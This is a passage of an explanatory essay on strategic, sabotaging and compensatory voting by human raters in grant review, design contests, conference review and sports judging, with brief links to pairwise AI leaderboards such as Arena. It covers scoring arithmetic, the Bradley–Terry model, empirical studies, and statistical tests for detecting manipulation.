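# Strategic and compensatory voting in peer review, and what it teaches about pairwise AI rankings

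## How ratings become rankings and why a rater may vote insincerely

Strategic voting in peer review means rating work higher or lower than one judges it to be, in order to change the result. Peer review here includes scientists scoring grant applications, authors reviewing papers for a conference to which they have also submitted, judges on a sports panel, and design contest entrants voting on each other's designs. Many of these raters care who wins because they are competing themselves or because a friend or compatriot is. A rater with no favourite may still vote insincerely to offset other raters' scores, which is called compensatory voting. For example, someone who thinks the rest of the panel is too generous may deliberately mark low to bring the total to what they think is right. Both practices matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because a common way to rank AI models is to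 ask people which of two answers is better, and companies train models on the same kind of choice.

### From ratings to a ranking

Raters hand in scores, rankings or choices between two items, and each kind of input needs its own arithmetic. Scores are the simplest. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, each member of a review panel privately gives a grant application a whole number from 1 (highest impact) to 9 (lowest). The panel's result is the mean,

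mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores of the n members. According to NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants from one of the NIH institutes, the agency rounds this mean to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so that an average of 1.34 becomes 13. How much harm can one insincere member do? A score changed by d moves the mean by d/n. On a panel of 20, a member who believes that an application deserves a 2 and writes a 9 worsens the mean by 0.35, which is three or four points on the final scale.

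ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, has applicants for observing time rank each other's proposals. According to ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*, each team (except those with very large requests) names one reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from 1, the strongest, to 10. Staff discard the worst rank each proposal received, average the others, adjust for the number of proposals in the same scientific category, and sort the proposals by the result. Rankings leave less room for spite than scores do. An NIH panel member could in principle give every application a 9, the worst score, but an ALMA reviewer can put only one proposal last, and moving one rival down moves another up.

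A choice between two items carries less information still, because the rater says which is better and nothing about the margin. The usual tool for turning many such pairwise comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each item i a strength Rᵢ, and the gap between two strengths fixes the chance that one item beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If an item leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the item has about a 64% chance of winning. The number 400 is a convention from chess, and the conversion table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2021), also gives 0.64 for leads of 99 to 106 points. Statisticians often prefer the natural exponential, 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)), and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper on AI rankings, uses this form. The two are the same model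 in different units, and one unit of β equals about 174 points.

In practice the strengths aren't known beforehand, so the analyst uses maximum likelihood, which finds the ratings that would have made the recorded results most probable. If there are only two items and i won 64 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting lead is 100 points. With more items, the ratings also link pairs that were never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the model puts A 200 points ahead of C and predicts that A will win 76% of the time, even if no rater ever saw A and C together. A vote on B against C therefore also changes the prediction for A against C.

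Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, first used the Elo system from chess. Elo adjusts both ratings after every game by a constant K times the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. This gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits a chess player who is improving but makes little sense for a model that stays the same. In December 2023 Arena switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all its votes, regardless of their order, with a tie counted as half a win and half a loss. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's leaderboards, fits the same model. If two models have each won 500 of their 1,000 matchups, flipping one result opens a gap of about 0.7 points between them. Manipulating such a ranking therefore takes many votes, while a single vote may be enough on a small panel.

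### Sincere and insincere votes

Suppose five people score a footbridge design from 0 to 10, and the mean score determines its rank. One of them, Ana, thinks it deserves a 6. If she gives it a 6, her vote is sincere, meaning that it reports her judgement. If she gives it a 3 to help another design finish ahead, her vote is strategic, meaning that it departs from her judgement in order to change the result.

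Some kinds of strategic voting have names. Sabotage is rating a rival's work lower than one thinks it deserves, as when Ana has entered a design herself and gives the footbridge a 1. Self-promotion is rating one's own work higher than it deserves, as when Ana gives her own entry a 10 but would have given a stranger a 7 for the same drawings. Collusion is agreeing with another rater or a contestant to favour certain entries. Two entrants who promise each other top marks are colluding, and so is a judge who has promised a contestant a high score.

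A compensatory vote is one that the voter sets to offset other votes, seen or expected, so that the total comes out where the voter thinks it belongs. Say the other four raters have each given the footbridge a 7. A sincere 6 from Ana would leave the mean at 6.8, which she considers too high. To bring it down to 6 she has to write 2, since (28 + 2)/5 = 6. In general, a rater who wants the mean of n scores to equal t, when the other scores sum to S, must write

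x = nt − S

provided that the scale goes that far. Ana honestly differs from the others by one point and writes a score that differs by five, and the only purpose is to make the panel's verdict match her honest one. Counter-voting is the narrower case in which she aims at votes that she believes to be dishonest. If she suspects that one of the 7s came from the designer's business partner, who privately thinks the bridge worth a 4, she may take three points off her own score to cancel the three that he added.

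A rater may give the bridge a 2 to compensate for other raters, to sabotage it, or because they dislike it, and the score sheet looks the same in each case. A harsh mark on its own is poor evidence of bad faith, because honest reviewers disagree a great deal. In five rounds of proposals at ALMA, more than a quarter of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers.

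### The contestant who also votes

A contestant who also votes may be tempted to vote insincerely, even in a group of three. Olckers and Walsh (2022) give an example in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey of procedures in which the competitors for a prize also decide who wins it. Three people, a, b and c, must give a prize to one of themselves. Each may nominate any of the others, but not themselves. The person with the most nominations wins, and ties are settled by a random draw. Suppose a nominates both b and c, and b nominates c. Before c votes, c has two nominations and b has one. If c thinks b is worthy and nominates b, the two tie and c wins with probability one half. If c leaves b out, c wins for certain.

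Banning self-nomination does not prevent this, because c gains by not nominating b, the closest rival. To avoid appearing grudging, c can still nominate a, who has no votes and cannot catch up. Olckers and Walsh point out that the temptation is the same when group members rank or grade each other instead of making nominations. A fixed number of prizes strengthens it, they add, because the person in second place then has a strong reason to speak badly of the person in first.

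Academic conferences have the same structure, because many reviewers are also authors with papers under review. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) observes that such a reviewer may raise their own paper's chance of acceptance by scoring competing papers low. At a big conference the gain from one low score must be slight, since it helps only if the rival paper and the reviewer's own are both near the cut-off, whereas in the group of three one low score decides the outcome. Designers can remove this gain entirely with an impartial mechanism, in which nobody's report can change their own chance of winning.

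### Where the compensatory vote comes from

The term comes from the study of elections. In *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* (2005), the political scientist Orit Kedar examined why moderate citizens in some countries vote for parties more extreme than themselves. Kedar proposed that these voters care about the policy parliament eventually produces and expect coalition bargaining to water down whatever they vote for, so they vote for a stronger version of the policy they want.

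In the model, policy P is a weighted average of the parties' positions, P = Σ sⱼpⱼ, where pⱼ is the position of party j and sⱼ its share of influence. The voter judges a party by comparing the policy that results with that party present and the policy that would result without it. For a voter who cares about nothing else, with an ideal point v and three parties A, B and C, the best place for party A to stand is

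p_A = (v − (s_B p_B + s_C p_C)) / s_A

Suppose a voter's ideal point is 4 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, party A has a quarter of the influence, and the other parties average 5. The formula gives (4 − 3.75)/0.25 = 1. This mildly left-wing voter wants a far-left party, because only a party at 1 pulls the compromise to 4. The less influence the party has, the more extreme it must be to do this. But a party that would pull policy past the voter's ideal point is less attractive, so the voter does not always prefer a more extreme party.

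Real voters also like a party that agrees with them, and Kedar used survey data from four countries to estimate how they balance the two motives. A weight of 1 means that voters choose the nearest party, and a weight near 0 means that they vote almost wholly to shift the outcome. With influence measured by seats in parliament, the weight was 0.54 in the Netherlands, 0.67 in Norway, 0.77 in Canada and 0.83 in Britain. The theory predicts this order, since Dutch and Norwegian parties have to share power and a British government usually does not. The Dutch result is solid, because the Netherlands has the lowest weight under all of Kedar's measures of influence. The order of Norway and Canada is less certain, because it reverses when vote shares replace seats, with Canada at 0.61 and Norway at 0.65. Four countries are also too few to show which feature of a political system makes the difference.

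Kedar's article calls this conduct "compensational" voting. Kedar's 2009 book, *Voting for Policy, Not Parties*, calls it the "compensatory vote" and extends the analysis to fourteen democracies and to presidential and federal elections. *Compensational Voting and Perceptions of Power Sharing and Compromise among Voters*, by Angelova, Müller and Bäck, still uses the older word when it discusses the compensational-vote model.

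The same logic applies almost unchanged to a rating panel. If each of n raters has an equal influence of 1/n, Kedar's formula for party A becomes x = nt − S, which is the calculation Ana made for the footbridge. However, a panel member may well compensate because a colleague is cheating, whereas the other parties in Kedar's parliament are not cheating.

Research on peer review has no settled name for this. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, reported that Olympic ski-jumping judges "compensate for" the national biases of others on the panel, and attributed this to a taste for fairness. Olckers and Walsh use the term "manipulation", as does Walsh (2011) in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, where voters manipulate an election by misreporting their preferences. Read literally, that definition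 covers both the compensating judge and the saboteur, though their aims are very different.

### Three kinds of rater

The best way to tell raters apart is by what they want. Some are contestants and want to win. Others are not competing but have a favourite they want to win. A third kind has no stake in any entry and only wants the total to be right.

In the footbridge example, suppose the other four raters have given 7s and Ana thinks the bridge deserves a 6. If she is a contestant with a rival design, she does best by giving a 0, or as near to 0 as she dares. If she has a favourite, she gives a 10 if the footbridge is that favourite and a 0 if it stands in the favourite's way. If she only wants the total to be right, she gives a 2, which brings the average to 6. If the other four had given 5s, her score as a contestant or partisan would be the same, but to make the total right she would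 need to give a 10. That vote depends on the other scores, so she has to see them or guess them. Some schemes make that easy. At NIAID's parent agency, the panel members assigned to study an application enter their scores first, and the rest of the panel can see those scores before voting.

Ski jumping offers evidence on two of the three, favouritism and compensation. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski examined top-level competitions from the 2010/11 to the 2016/17 season and found that judges gave their compatriots significantly higher scores. They did not find that the other judges scored a jumper differently when one of the jumper's compatriots sat on the panel. The compensation that Zitzewitz saw in earlier Olympic data is therefore less certain than the favouritism.

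An impartial mechanism removes a contestant's selfish reason to mark down a rival, but a partisan still has a reason to vote insincerely, because the partisan's report still affects whether the favourite wins. One person can be both a contestant and a partisan. An ALMA reviewer belongs to a team competing for telescope time, and may also have old collaborators on other teams. ALMA lets reviewers list the people with whom they have a conflict of interest and does not assign them those people's proposals, but every reviewer is still a contestant.

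## Testing whether contestants mark down their rivals

To prove sabotage, an organiser would have to know what the rater privately thought of the rival's work, which nobody can observe. The true quality of a T-shirt design or a research paper is also unknown. Researchers therefore compare a contestant's ratings of rivals with the ratings the same person gives when they have nothing to gain, and with the ratings that people with nothing to gain give the same work.

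### Ten years of T-shirt contests

Threadless, an online shop that prints T-shirts designed by its members, held a weekly design contest. Members rated the entries from 0 to 5 stars for seven days. They could see how many people had rated a design but not its average, and they never learned who had given which rating, so a designer could mark down a rival in secret. Staff then chose three to six winners from the designs with the highest averages. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analyses the company's records from 2001 to 2011, which cover 38 million ratings by 74,525 designers of 154,086 entries in 511 contests.

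The records are especially useful because the same designers were contestants in some weeks and bystanders in others. The average designer rated in nine contests and entered only one or two of them. Rivals in the same contest gave about 7.8 million of the ratings, and bystanders gave 30 million.

A simple comparison of the two groups would not be enough, because some people are harsh with everybody and some designs deserve a zero. Riedl and colleagues remove both differences with fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for every rater and every entry:

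P(zero stars) = β₁ × (rater is in the same contest) + β₂ × (entry is the rater's own) + αᵢ + αₛ

Here αᵢ is rater i's usual tendency to give zeros, and αₛ is the tendency of entry s to attract them. Suppose a rater gives zeros to 30% of entries in weeks when they aren't competing, and a group of entries draws zeros ten percentage points more often than average. The rater should then give zeros to 40% of that group. If the rater gives zeros to 45% of it in weeks when they are competing, the extra five points count toward β₁, which can therefore be estimated without knowing how good the entries really are.

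The method assumes that bystanders rate sincerely. A designer with an old grudge might mark the same person down every week, whether competing or not, and the comparison would not show it. Riedl and colleagues separately analyzed pairs of designers with ten or more encounters and still found that competing increased the number of zeros more when the rater was more skilled.

### Kind to most, harsh to the strongest

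On average, contestants were slightly kinder to their rivals than they would have been as bystanders. They were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a rival zero stars, and their ratings were 0.024 stars higher. An organiser who looked only at these averages would conclude that nobody was cheating.

The picture changed when Riedl and colleagues took skill into account, measuring it by the average rating of a designer's earlier entries. Their estimates give the following change, in percentage points, in the chance of a zero when the rater is competing:

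change = −7.1 + 1.2 × (rater's skill) + 1.9 × (rival's skill)

| | Rival with skill 1 | Rival with skill 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with skill 1 | −4.0 | +1.7 |
| Rater with skill 4 | −0.4 | +5.3 |

When rater and rival are equally skilled, the change turns from negative to positive at a skill of about 2.3 stars. That is almost exactly the average skill on the site, which helps to explain why leniency and sabotage nearly cancel in the overall figure. Riedl and colleagues put the largest increase, between the most skilled rivals, at 6%, but few designers were that skilled. For a rater and a rival who are each one standard deviation above average, the same formula gives an increase of just under two points.

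Self-interest would produce much the same pattern. Riedl and colleagues assume that an entrant's chance of winning is the entry's total rating divided by the total for all entries. Their example has a $5,000 prize, ten strong entrants whose work deserves 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, thirty weak entrants whose work deserves 0.2, and a hundred bystanders. All 140 people rate every entry. If they all rate sincerely, a strong entry receives a total of 112, a weak one 28, and all the entries together 1,960, so each strong entrant has a 5.7% chance of winning. A strong entrant who gives one strong rival a 0 instead of 0.8 cuts the combined total to 1,959.2 and gains about 12 cents in expected winnings. Giving a weak rival a 0 gains a strong entrant about 3 cents, as does giving a strong rival a 0 for a weak entrant. The gains are tiny because all the other entrants also benefit when one entry's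 rating falls. Slight discomfort about lying could easily outweigh a gain of 3 cents but might not outweigh 12.

This arithmetic cannot explain why contestants are lenient toward weak rivals. Riedl and colleagues suggest that raters overrate weak entrants to make up, morally, for rating strong ones harshly. As evidence, they show that a designer's ratings spread out more in weeks when the designer is competing, especially if the designer is skilled. The figures in the table do not fit this idea well. Highly skilled raters do the most sabotage and so have the most to make up for, yet they show weak rivals almost no leniency. Most of the leniency is from weak designers toward other weak designers. Contestants were also more generous to first-time entrants, which ordinary sympathy seems enough to explain.

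### Five stars for oneself

In the same model, self-promotion earns a rater much more than sabotage does, because the rater keeps the whole benefit. A weak entrant who raises their own score from 0.2 to 1 gains about $2, and a strong entrant who goes from 0.8 to 1 gains 48 cents. Threadless let designers rate their own work, and three quarters of them did. 97% of their self-ratings were five stars, while the average rating for somebody else's design was 1.80. As the model predicts, skilled designers promoted themselves somewhat less.

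Pride could produce the same numbers, since many people honestly think their own work is the best. To separate pride from strategy, Riedl and colleagues used a rule change. From April 2005, Threadless dropped any design that averaged below 1.5 stars after 100 ratings. Before the change, a designer's own rating typically arrived 43% of the way through that design's ratings. Afterwards, it arrived 25% of the way through. Designers evidently wanted their vote to count before the cut. But a designer who sincerely thought the work deserved five stars would have hurried too, so the timing does not show whether the score was honest.

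Designers who had given themselves top marks were about three percentage points more likely to give rivals zero stars than those who had not. When Riedl and colleagues compared each designer only with their own behaviour in other contests, the difference almost disappeared and changed sign, to −0.2 points. The link apparently reflects differences between designers, with some tending to both promote themselves and mark down rivals, and others doing neither.

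### What the prize did, and who won

A designer who has just finished an entry may judge other people's work more critically even when not trying to win. If that alone explained the extra zeros, the size of the prize should not matter. In July 2005 Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced the change on the day it took effect, so nobody could hold back a design for the larger prize. Over the next six months, competing raised the chance of a zero by 2.2 percentage points more than it had in the six months before. Repeating the comparison with a false start date four weeks earlier showed a small fall instead. Bystanders' ratings of the entries also rose, from 1.18 to 1.39 stars, so worse designs are unlikely to explain the increase in zeros after the prize doubled.

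This is the strongest evidence in the study that contestants marked rivals down for gain, though it shows a shift in behaviour rather than open hostility. Competing made a zero 3.7 percentage points less likely before the prize increased and 1.5 points less likely afterwards, so the average contestant's leniency fell by more than half. The new rule about dropping weak designs also came in during the "before" period, so the prize was not the only difference between the two halves of the year.

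To see whether contestants' ratings changed who won, Riedl and colleagues deleted all of them and ranked the designs again. A different design came first in 12% of contests, and in 25% of close ones. They call this an upper limit, and it is a generous one, because deleting any large batch of ratings can change which design comes first. When they deleted the same number of ratings from randomly chosen raters, first place changed in 10.7% of contests and 13.8% of close ones. Across all contests, then, the contestants' votes made very little difference beyond chance. In close contests the excess was about eleven percentage points, so these are the contests organisers should worry about. Even there the effect on prizes is uncertain, because staff picked several winners from near the top of the ranking and did not automatically choose the first.

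Sabotage may also have affected which designers came back. Designers in the least skilled fifth were 16% less likely to enter the following week if they had suffered one standard deviation more sabotage than average, while those in the most skilled fifth were 12% more likely to. Riedl and colleagues conclude that a site might benefit from tolerating strategic voting within limits, because it keeps the best designers engaged. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a measure of sabotage that they inferred from the gap between actual ratings and those their model predicted.

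### Experiments that assign the stakes

Threadless designers chose when to compete, but in a laboratory the researcher can make that choice. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) built a small imitation of scientific publishing in which people drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. One of the researchers describes the design in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. In every round, each of the 144 participants scored three pictures by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money. In one condition, every displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the successful artists divided the reward among themselves, so each earned less when more rivals were on display.

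When reviewers had to share, some deliberately marked down pictures that were competing with their own for the same exhibition. Balietti and colleagues found more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers under competition, but the pictures also became more varied and innovative. Reviewers rejected more work under competition, too. Balietti and colleagues then collected 23,627 ratings from outsiders and found that much of the extra rejected work was good, so the average quality of the pictures on display did not improve.

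Unlike a picture's score, a count of envelopes can be checked. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had subjects stuff envelopes and address them by hand. In one treatment, subjects also counted their rivals' envelopes and judged the handwriting, and their pay depended partly on these reports. They often understated a rival's work, but only slightly. The larger loss came from subjects working less when they expected rivals to undermine them. The tournament raised effort only when subjects could not undermine each other. In Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), an earlier version of the same paper, an independent auditor also rated the quality of the work. Adjusting for quality further reduced the tournament's benefit, because the work became more careless. An organiser who checks only for false scores would not detect these losses in effort and quality.

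Subjects also told small lies in an experiment where large ones would have paid well. Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, put 140 subjects into groups of five at the University of Gothenburg and gave them three minutes to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each subject then scored all five answer sheets from 0 to 10, including their own. They learned of this scoring rule only after finishing the task. The subject with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor (about $50), and the others received 50 kronor each. The scores stayed secret, and the group learned only who had won.

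Anyone who cared only about the money should have written 10 for themselves and 0 for the other four. If everybody had done so, all five would have tied on 10 points and a random draw would have chosen the winner. Only eight of the 140 contestants (5.7%) did this. The rest gave themselves 7.14 on average and others 4.32. If everyone had scored accurately, those two averages would have been equal. The gap mixes self-promotion, sabotage and sincere vanity, and the averages alone don't show how much each contributed.

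Dufwenberg and colleagues also ranked the answer sheets objectively, by how many ideas each contained and how rare those ideas were in an earlier study. The best player in a group won 38% of the time, the second best 30%, the third 19%, the fourth 11%, and the worst never. Chance would have given each of them 20%. The contest was therefore a poor way to find the best player, but it was much better than picking at random, even though the players had an incentive to lie.

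Their explanation is that people dislike being thought cheats. In their model, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth

1 − θ × c

where c is the amount of cheating that the others believe the winner did and θ is how much the player minds. Cheating here means the points by which a player overrates their own work, plus the average number of points by which they underrate each rival. Everyone in the group has seen the answer sheets, so a player who wins with a poor one is exposed, and the exposure is worse the poorer the sheet. It follows that people should cheat less when cheating is easier to spot. To test this, Dufwenberg and colleagues told half the subjects that the whole group would see the objective ranking at the end. Two of these subjects chose the extreme scores, against six of the others, which is the predicted direction but a very small number of people. The best player's chance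 of winning barely changed. A simpler explanation, that many people are uncomfortable lying even when nobody will find out, fits the main result about as well.

### A test for rankings

Rankings need a different test from scores. When reviewers give scores, a selfish reviewer does best by giving everyone the lowest score, however good their own work is. An organiser can therefore look for unusually low marks, and Balietti and colleagues caught their reviewers this way, by comparing the scores with a truthful reference. That test fails for rankings, because every reviewer who ranks three papers gives one first place, one second and one third, whether honest or not. The most useful lie also varies from person to person. A reviewer whose own paper is just behind one of the three has a reason to rank that one low, even if it is not the best of them.

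Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2021), in *Catch Me if I Can*, test for this dependence. An honest ranking should be unrelated to the reviewer's own submission, while a strategic one should help it. For each reviewer, they take the final position of the reviewer's own paper and subtract the average position it would have reached if the reviewer had ranked the assigned papers at random. If a paper finished fourth but would have averaged 4.6, the difference is −0.6, which means its author's ranking helped it. This doesn't prove that the author was strategic, because an honest ranking will also help or hurt the reviewer's paper by chance. These chance effects should roughly balance over many honest reviewers, so the test adds up the differences for all reviewers.

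To find out how low the sum can fall by chance, they keep every ranking as it is but shuffle which paper belongs to which reviewer, leaving out any arrangement in which somebody would have reviewed their own paper. They compute the sum again for each arrangement. If the reviewers ranked without regard to their own papers, the real sum should look like any of the others. Suppose the real sum is −9, and only 12 of 1,000 shuffled arrangements give a sum that low. The chance of such a result without manipulation is then about 1%, so the organiser has good reason to think that some reviewers ranked papers to help their own.

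The guarantee against false alarms requires two assumptions. First, the organiser must have assigned papers at random, apart from conflicts of interest. Stelmakh and colleagues can relax this for some other fixed patterns of assignment, but the guarantee fails when conferences match papers to reviewers by topic, as they usually do. Second, a reviewer's honest tastes must be unrelated to what they submitted. This looks doubtful in science, where people tend to write the kind of paper they admire, so an honest reviewer with strong tastes might appear to help or harm their own paper.

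Stelmakh and colleagues tried the test on participants in an experiment that gave them a reason to manipulate, and on simulations built from those participants' answers. They report strong detection power, without having to specify in advance which kind of manipulation to look for. This is an advantage over tests that check only for low scores, which a careful saboteur can evade. They cite Huang and others (2019), whose strategic raters lower the scores of good work and raise the scores of bad work. This leaves the average score unchanged, so a reviewer who does it looks no harsher than anyone else.

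### Checks on one's own data

If the rules allow self-ratings, an organiser who knows who rated what can begin with those. It takes a few minutes to count how many are at the top of the scale and recalculate the ranking without any self-ratings. At Threadless, removing them changed first place in only 7 of the 511 contests, so self-promotion may do little harm when almost everybody does it and many other people vote.

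The next step is to compare raters who had an entry in the contest with raters who did not. The two groups' average scores may differ for reasons other than rivalry. At a conference, for example, the reviewers who did not submit a paper may be mostly senior. If senior reviewers mark more generously, the reviewers who did submit will seem to be marking down their rivals even if they are just stricter with every paper. An organiser with records from several years can compare each reviewer's scores in years when they submitted a paper with their scores in years when they did not. If only one year is available, the organiser can match reviewers by seniority and compare the scores that the two groups gave to the same papers, though this test is weaker.

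The organiser should then look separately at how strong contestants rate strong rivals, whatever the average shows, since that is where the sabotage at Threadless was found. A change in the prize or the acceptance rate gives another chance to test the motive, provided that little else changed at the same time. Some schemes, such as ALMA's, have no bystanders, and the shuffling test is the natural choice for them if proposals are assigned close enough to randomly. Finally, the organiser can delete the contestants' votes and see whether the winners change, but only alongside random deletions of the same size, because the 12% at Threadless would have looked scandalous without that comparison.

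Even if the checks show that contestants gave their rivals lower scores, the organiser still has to consider whether they did so to offset other people's inflated scores. If the checks show no difference, the first explanation to consider is that there were too few ratings. Suppose bystanders give the lowest score 30% of the time and contestants 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the organiser needs about 8,000 ratings from each group, and more if ratings by the same person or of the same entry tend to be similar. A five-point difference needs about 1,300 from each group. Most grant panels and small conferences will never have that many, and a few dishonest votes, too few to detect statistically, can decide a close result.

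More data would not solve every problem. Comparing raters with themselves cannot reveal a constant grudge, and the shuffling test detects manipulation only when it helps the manipulator's own work, so it may miss inept sabotage. The tests also miss a rater with no entry who wants a friend to win. All the comparisons with bystanders treat this rater as neutral, so the rater's biased scores become part of the standard by which the organiser judges everyone else.

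## Telling a compensating vote from an honest one

Suppose nine people have rated a design on a scale from 1 to 10, and their ratings average 8.0. A tenth rater, who can see this average, thinks the design deserves a 7. If she votes 7, the average falls to 7.9. If she votes 1, it falls to 7.3, which is much closer to what she thinks is right. She would have to vote −2 to bring it down to 7, by the formula Ana used for the footbridge, but the lowest possible vote is 1. Suppose she votes 1, and an eleventh rater thinks the design deserves an 8. An honest 8 would raise the average only from 7.3 to 7.36, so he votes 10 and raises it to 7.55.

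These two raters disagree by only one point, but they submitted the lowest and highest scores on the scale. She had six points of room below her honest score and he had only two above his, so together they pulled the average below the 7.91 it would have been if both had voted honestly. When most ratings are near the top of a scale, critics can compensate more strongly than admirers.

Averaging encourages this escalation because each point of exaggeration moves the result by the same amount, 1/n, and carries no penalty. A rater who disagrees with the average can keep exaggerating until it matches their own view or their rating reaches the end of the scale. In a large poll, even a small disagreement takes them to the end of the scale. With 100 ratings, moving the average by a tenth of a point requires changing one rating by ten points, and a scale from 1 to 10 allows a change of at most nine.

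You can't tell a rater's motive from the 1 alone, or from Ana's 2, but you can sometimes tell it from how a vote depends on other people's votes. An honest rater who has already made up her mind gives the same score whatever the others give. A compensating rater scores lower when the others score higher. With nine other raters, a rise of 0.1 in their average lowers the compensating vote by 0.9. A rater who follows the crowd scores higher when the others do. The most direct test is therefore to change the votes that raters see and measure how their own votes change. This test would miss raters who offset only their own earlier votes, as Threadless designers may have done when they were lenient toward weak rivals.

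### Where the exaggeration stops

LeGrand and Cytron's *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* shows that if everyone compensates and can keep revising, the votes can always settle, and the average is then the same however the voters got there. The paper uses a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that each voter wants the average to be as close as possible to a personal ideal, r. A voter who can see the other votes does best by using Ana's formula, x = nt − S, with r as the target t, or by choosing the nearest end of the scale if the answer is off it. The votes are in equilibrium when following this rule would change nobody's vote.

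Three voters might have ideal averages of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. LeGrand and Cytron's procedure for finding an equilibrium starts every vote at 0 and lets the voter with the highest ideal move first. That voter would need to vote 3 × 0.9 − 0 = 2.7 to bring the average to 0.9, so votes the maximum, 1. The middle voter would need 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and also votes 1. The last would need 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 and votes 0. The average is 0.67, compared with 0.70 if all three had voted honestly. The first two would still like it higher and the third would like it lower, but each has already voted as high or as low as the scale allows.

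To see why every equilibrium has the same average, call that average φ. Everyone whose ideal is above φ must be voting 1, or they would still be pushing it up, and everyone whose ideal is below φ must be voting 0. Only people whose ideal is exactly φ can be voting anything in between. The votes add up to nφ, so

(number of ideals above φ) ≤ nφ ≤ (number of ideals at or above φ)

Suppose there were a second equilibrium with a higher average, ψ. By the right-hand side, nψ is no more than the number of people with ideals at or above ψ. All of those people have ideals above φ, and by the left-hand side at most nφ people do. So nψ would be no more than nφ, which contradicts ψ being higher.

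The individual votes can still differ from one equilibrium to another. If five voters have ideals of 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.88, the first votes 0, the last two vote 1, and the two with ideals of 0.7 cast votes that sum to 1.5. The average is 0.7 whether those two vote 0.75 each or 0.5 and 1.

The organiser loses nearly all information about individual opinions. Votes of 0, 1 and 1 could come from ideals of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, from three people who almost agree, at 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67, or from three who disagree completely, at 0, 1 and 1. An average of 0.67 now means only that two thirds of the voters wanted a higher one. LeGrand and Cytron suggest avoiding this loss by collecting ratings and having a computer work out the equilibrium. Nobody can then gain by exaggerating, since the calculation already applies as much exaggeration as would help each voter, and the honest ratings remain on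 file.

On most websites, people vote once and leave, so the voting never settles and the result depends on who votes last. If the voters with ideals of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 arrive in that order and each compensates for the votes already there, they vote 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the average is 0.8. If they arrive in the reverse order, they vote 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the average is 0.5.

People do vote differently depending on how their votes are combined. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann in which significantly fewer people voted sincerely under an average than under a median. But those subjects were dividing a budget among projects that each of them valued differently, while judges and reviewers are supposed to be measuring the same thing. The evidence that judges and reviewers compensate is much more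 mixed.

### Ski jumpers, skaters and horses

*How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that when a ski jumper gets a bonus from a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges lower their scores just enough to cancel it. In figure skating, Zitzewitz found, the other judges add to the bonus. Skaters even did better when a compatriot was judging a different event, which is hard to explain unless judges were trading votes.

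In ski jumping, the offset was stronger when the compatriot judge came from a country with a history of strong bias, according to *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of 68 publications. This fits compensation well, because compensating judges would deduct more where they expected a larger bonus.

Krumer and colleagues found no such offset in later seasons, but they could have missed a small one despite the size of their dataset. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* gives the total as 76,775 scores from 203 competitions, or about 15,000 jumps with five judges each. Russian judges, who were especially biased, gave compatriots 0.22 points extra. If all five scores counted, the other four judges could cancel this by lowering their scores by an average of 0.055 points each, the equivalent of taking half a point off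 one jump in nine. Compensation is also harder to measure than favouritism, which a researcher can detect by comparing five judges' scores for the same jump. Detecting compensation requires comparing jumps that had a compatriot on the panel with jumps that did not, and those may differ in quality, venue and crowd.

Braeunig reports that Krumer and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to home advantage, because the apparent effect on the other judges loses much of its significance once the analysis controls for home advantage. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't obviously explain Zitzewitz's result. If home crowds push scores up, and home jumpers are more likely to have a judge from their own country, then ignoring the crowd should make the other judges look too generous, but Zitzewitz found them slightly harsh.

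In a third study of ski jumping, Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner analysed 126 competitions. LMU's *Lack of transparency influences ski jumping competition* (2022) reports that national bias grew when the pandemic kept spectators away. According to Braeunig, they also found that judges reinforced each other's national bias, though this was significant only without an audience. The three ski jumping studies therefore found compensation, no effect and reinforcement, respectively. Braeunig counts six studies of such indirect effects across all sports, and among the findings described, only Zitzewitz's shows compensation. Judges in dressage, as in figure skating, tended to favour competitors who had a compatriot on the panel.

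Reinforcement need not involve a deal, since a judge may simply dislike being the odd one out. Braeunig cites work by Lee on figure skating, where judges moved closer to their colleagues after giving an extreme score. Fear of standing out would also discourage compensation, because a compensating score is deliberately unusual. On this evidence, compensation by ski-jumping judges is plausible but far from settled, and an organiser shouldn't count on a panel to cancel its own biases.

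### False votes on websites

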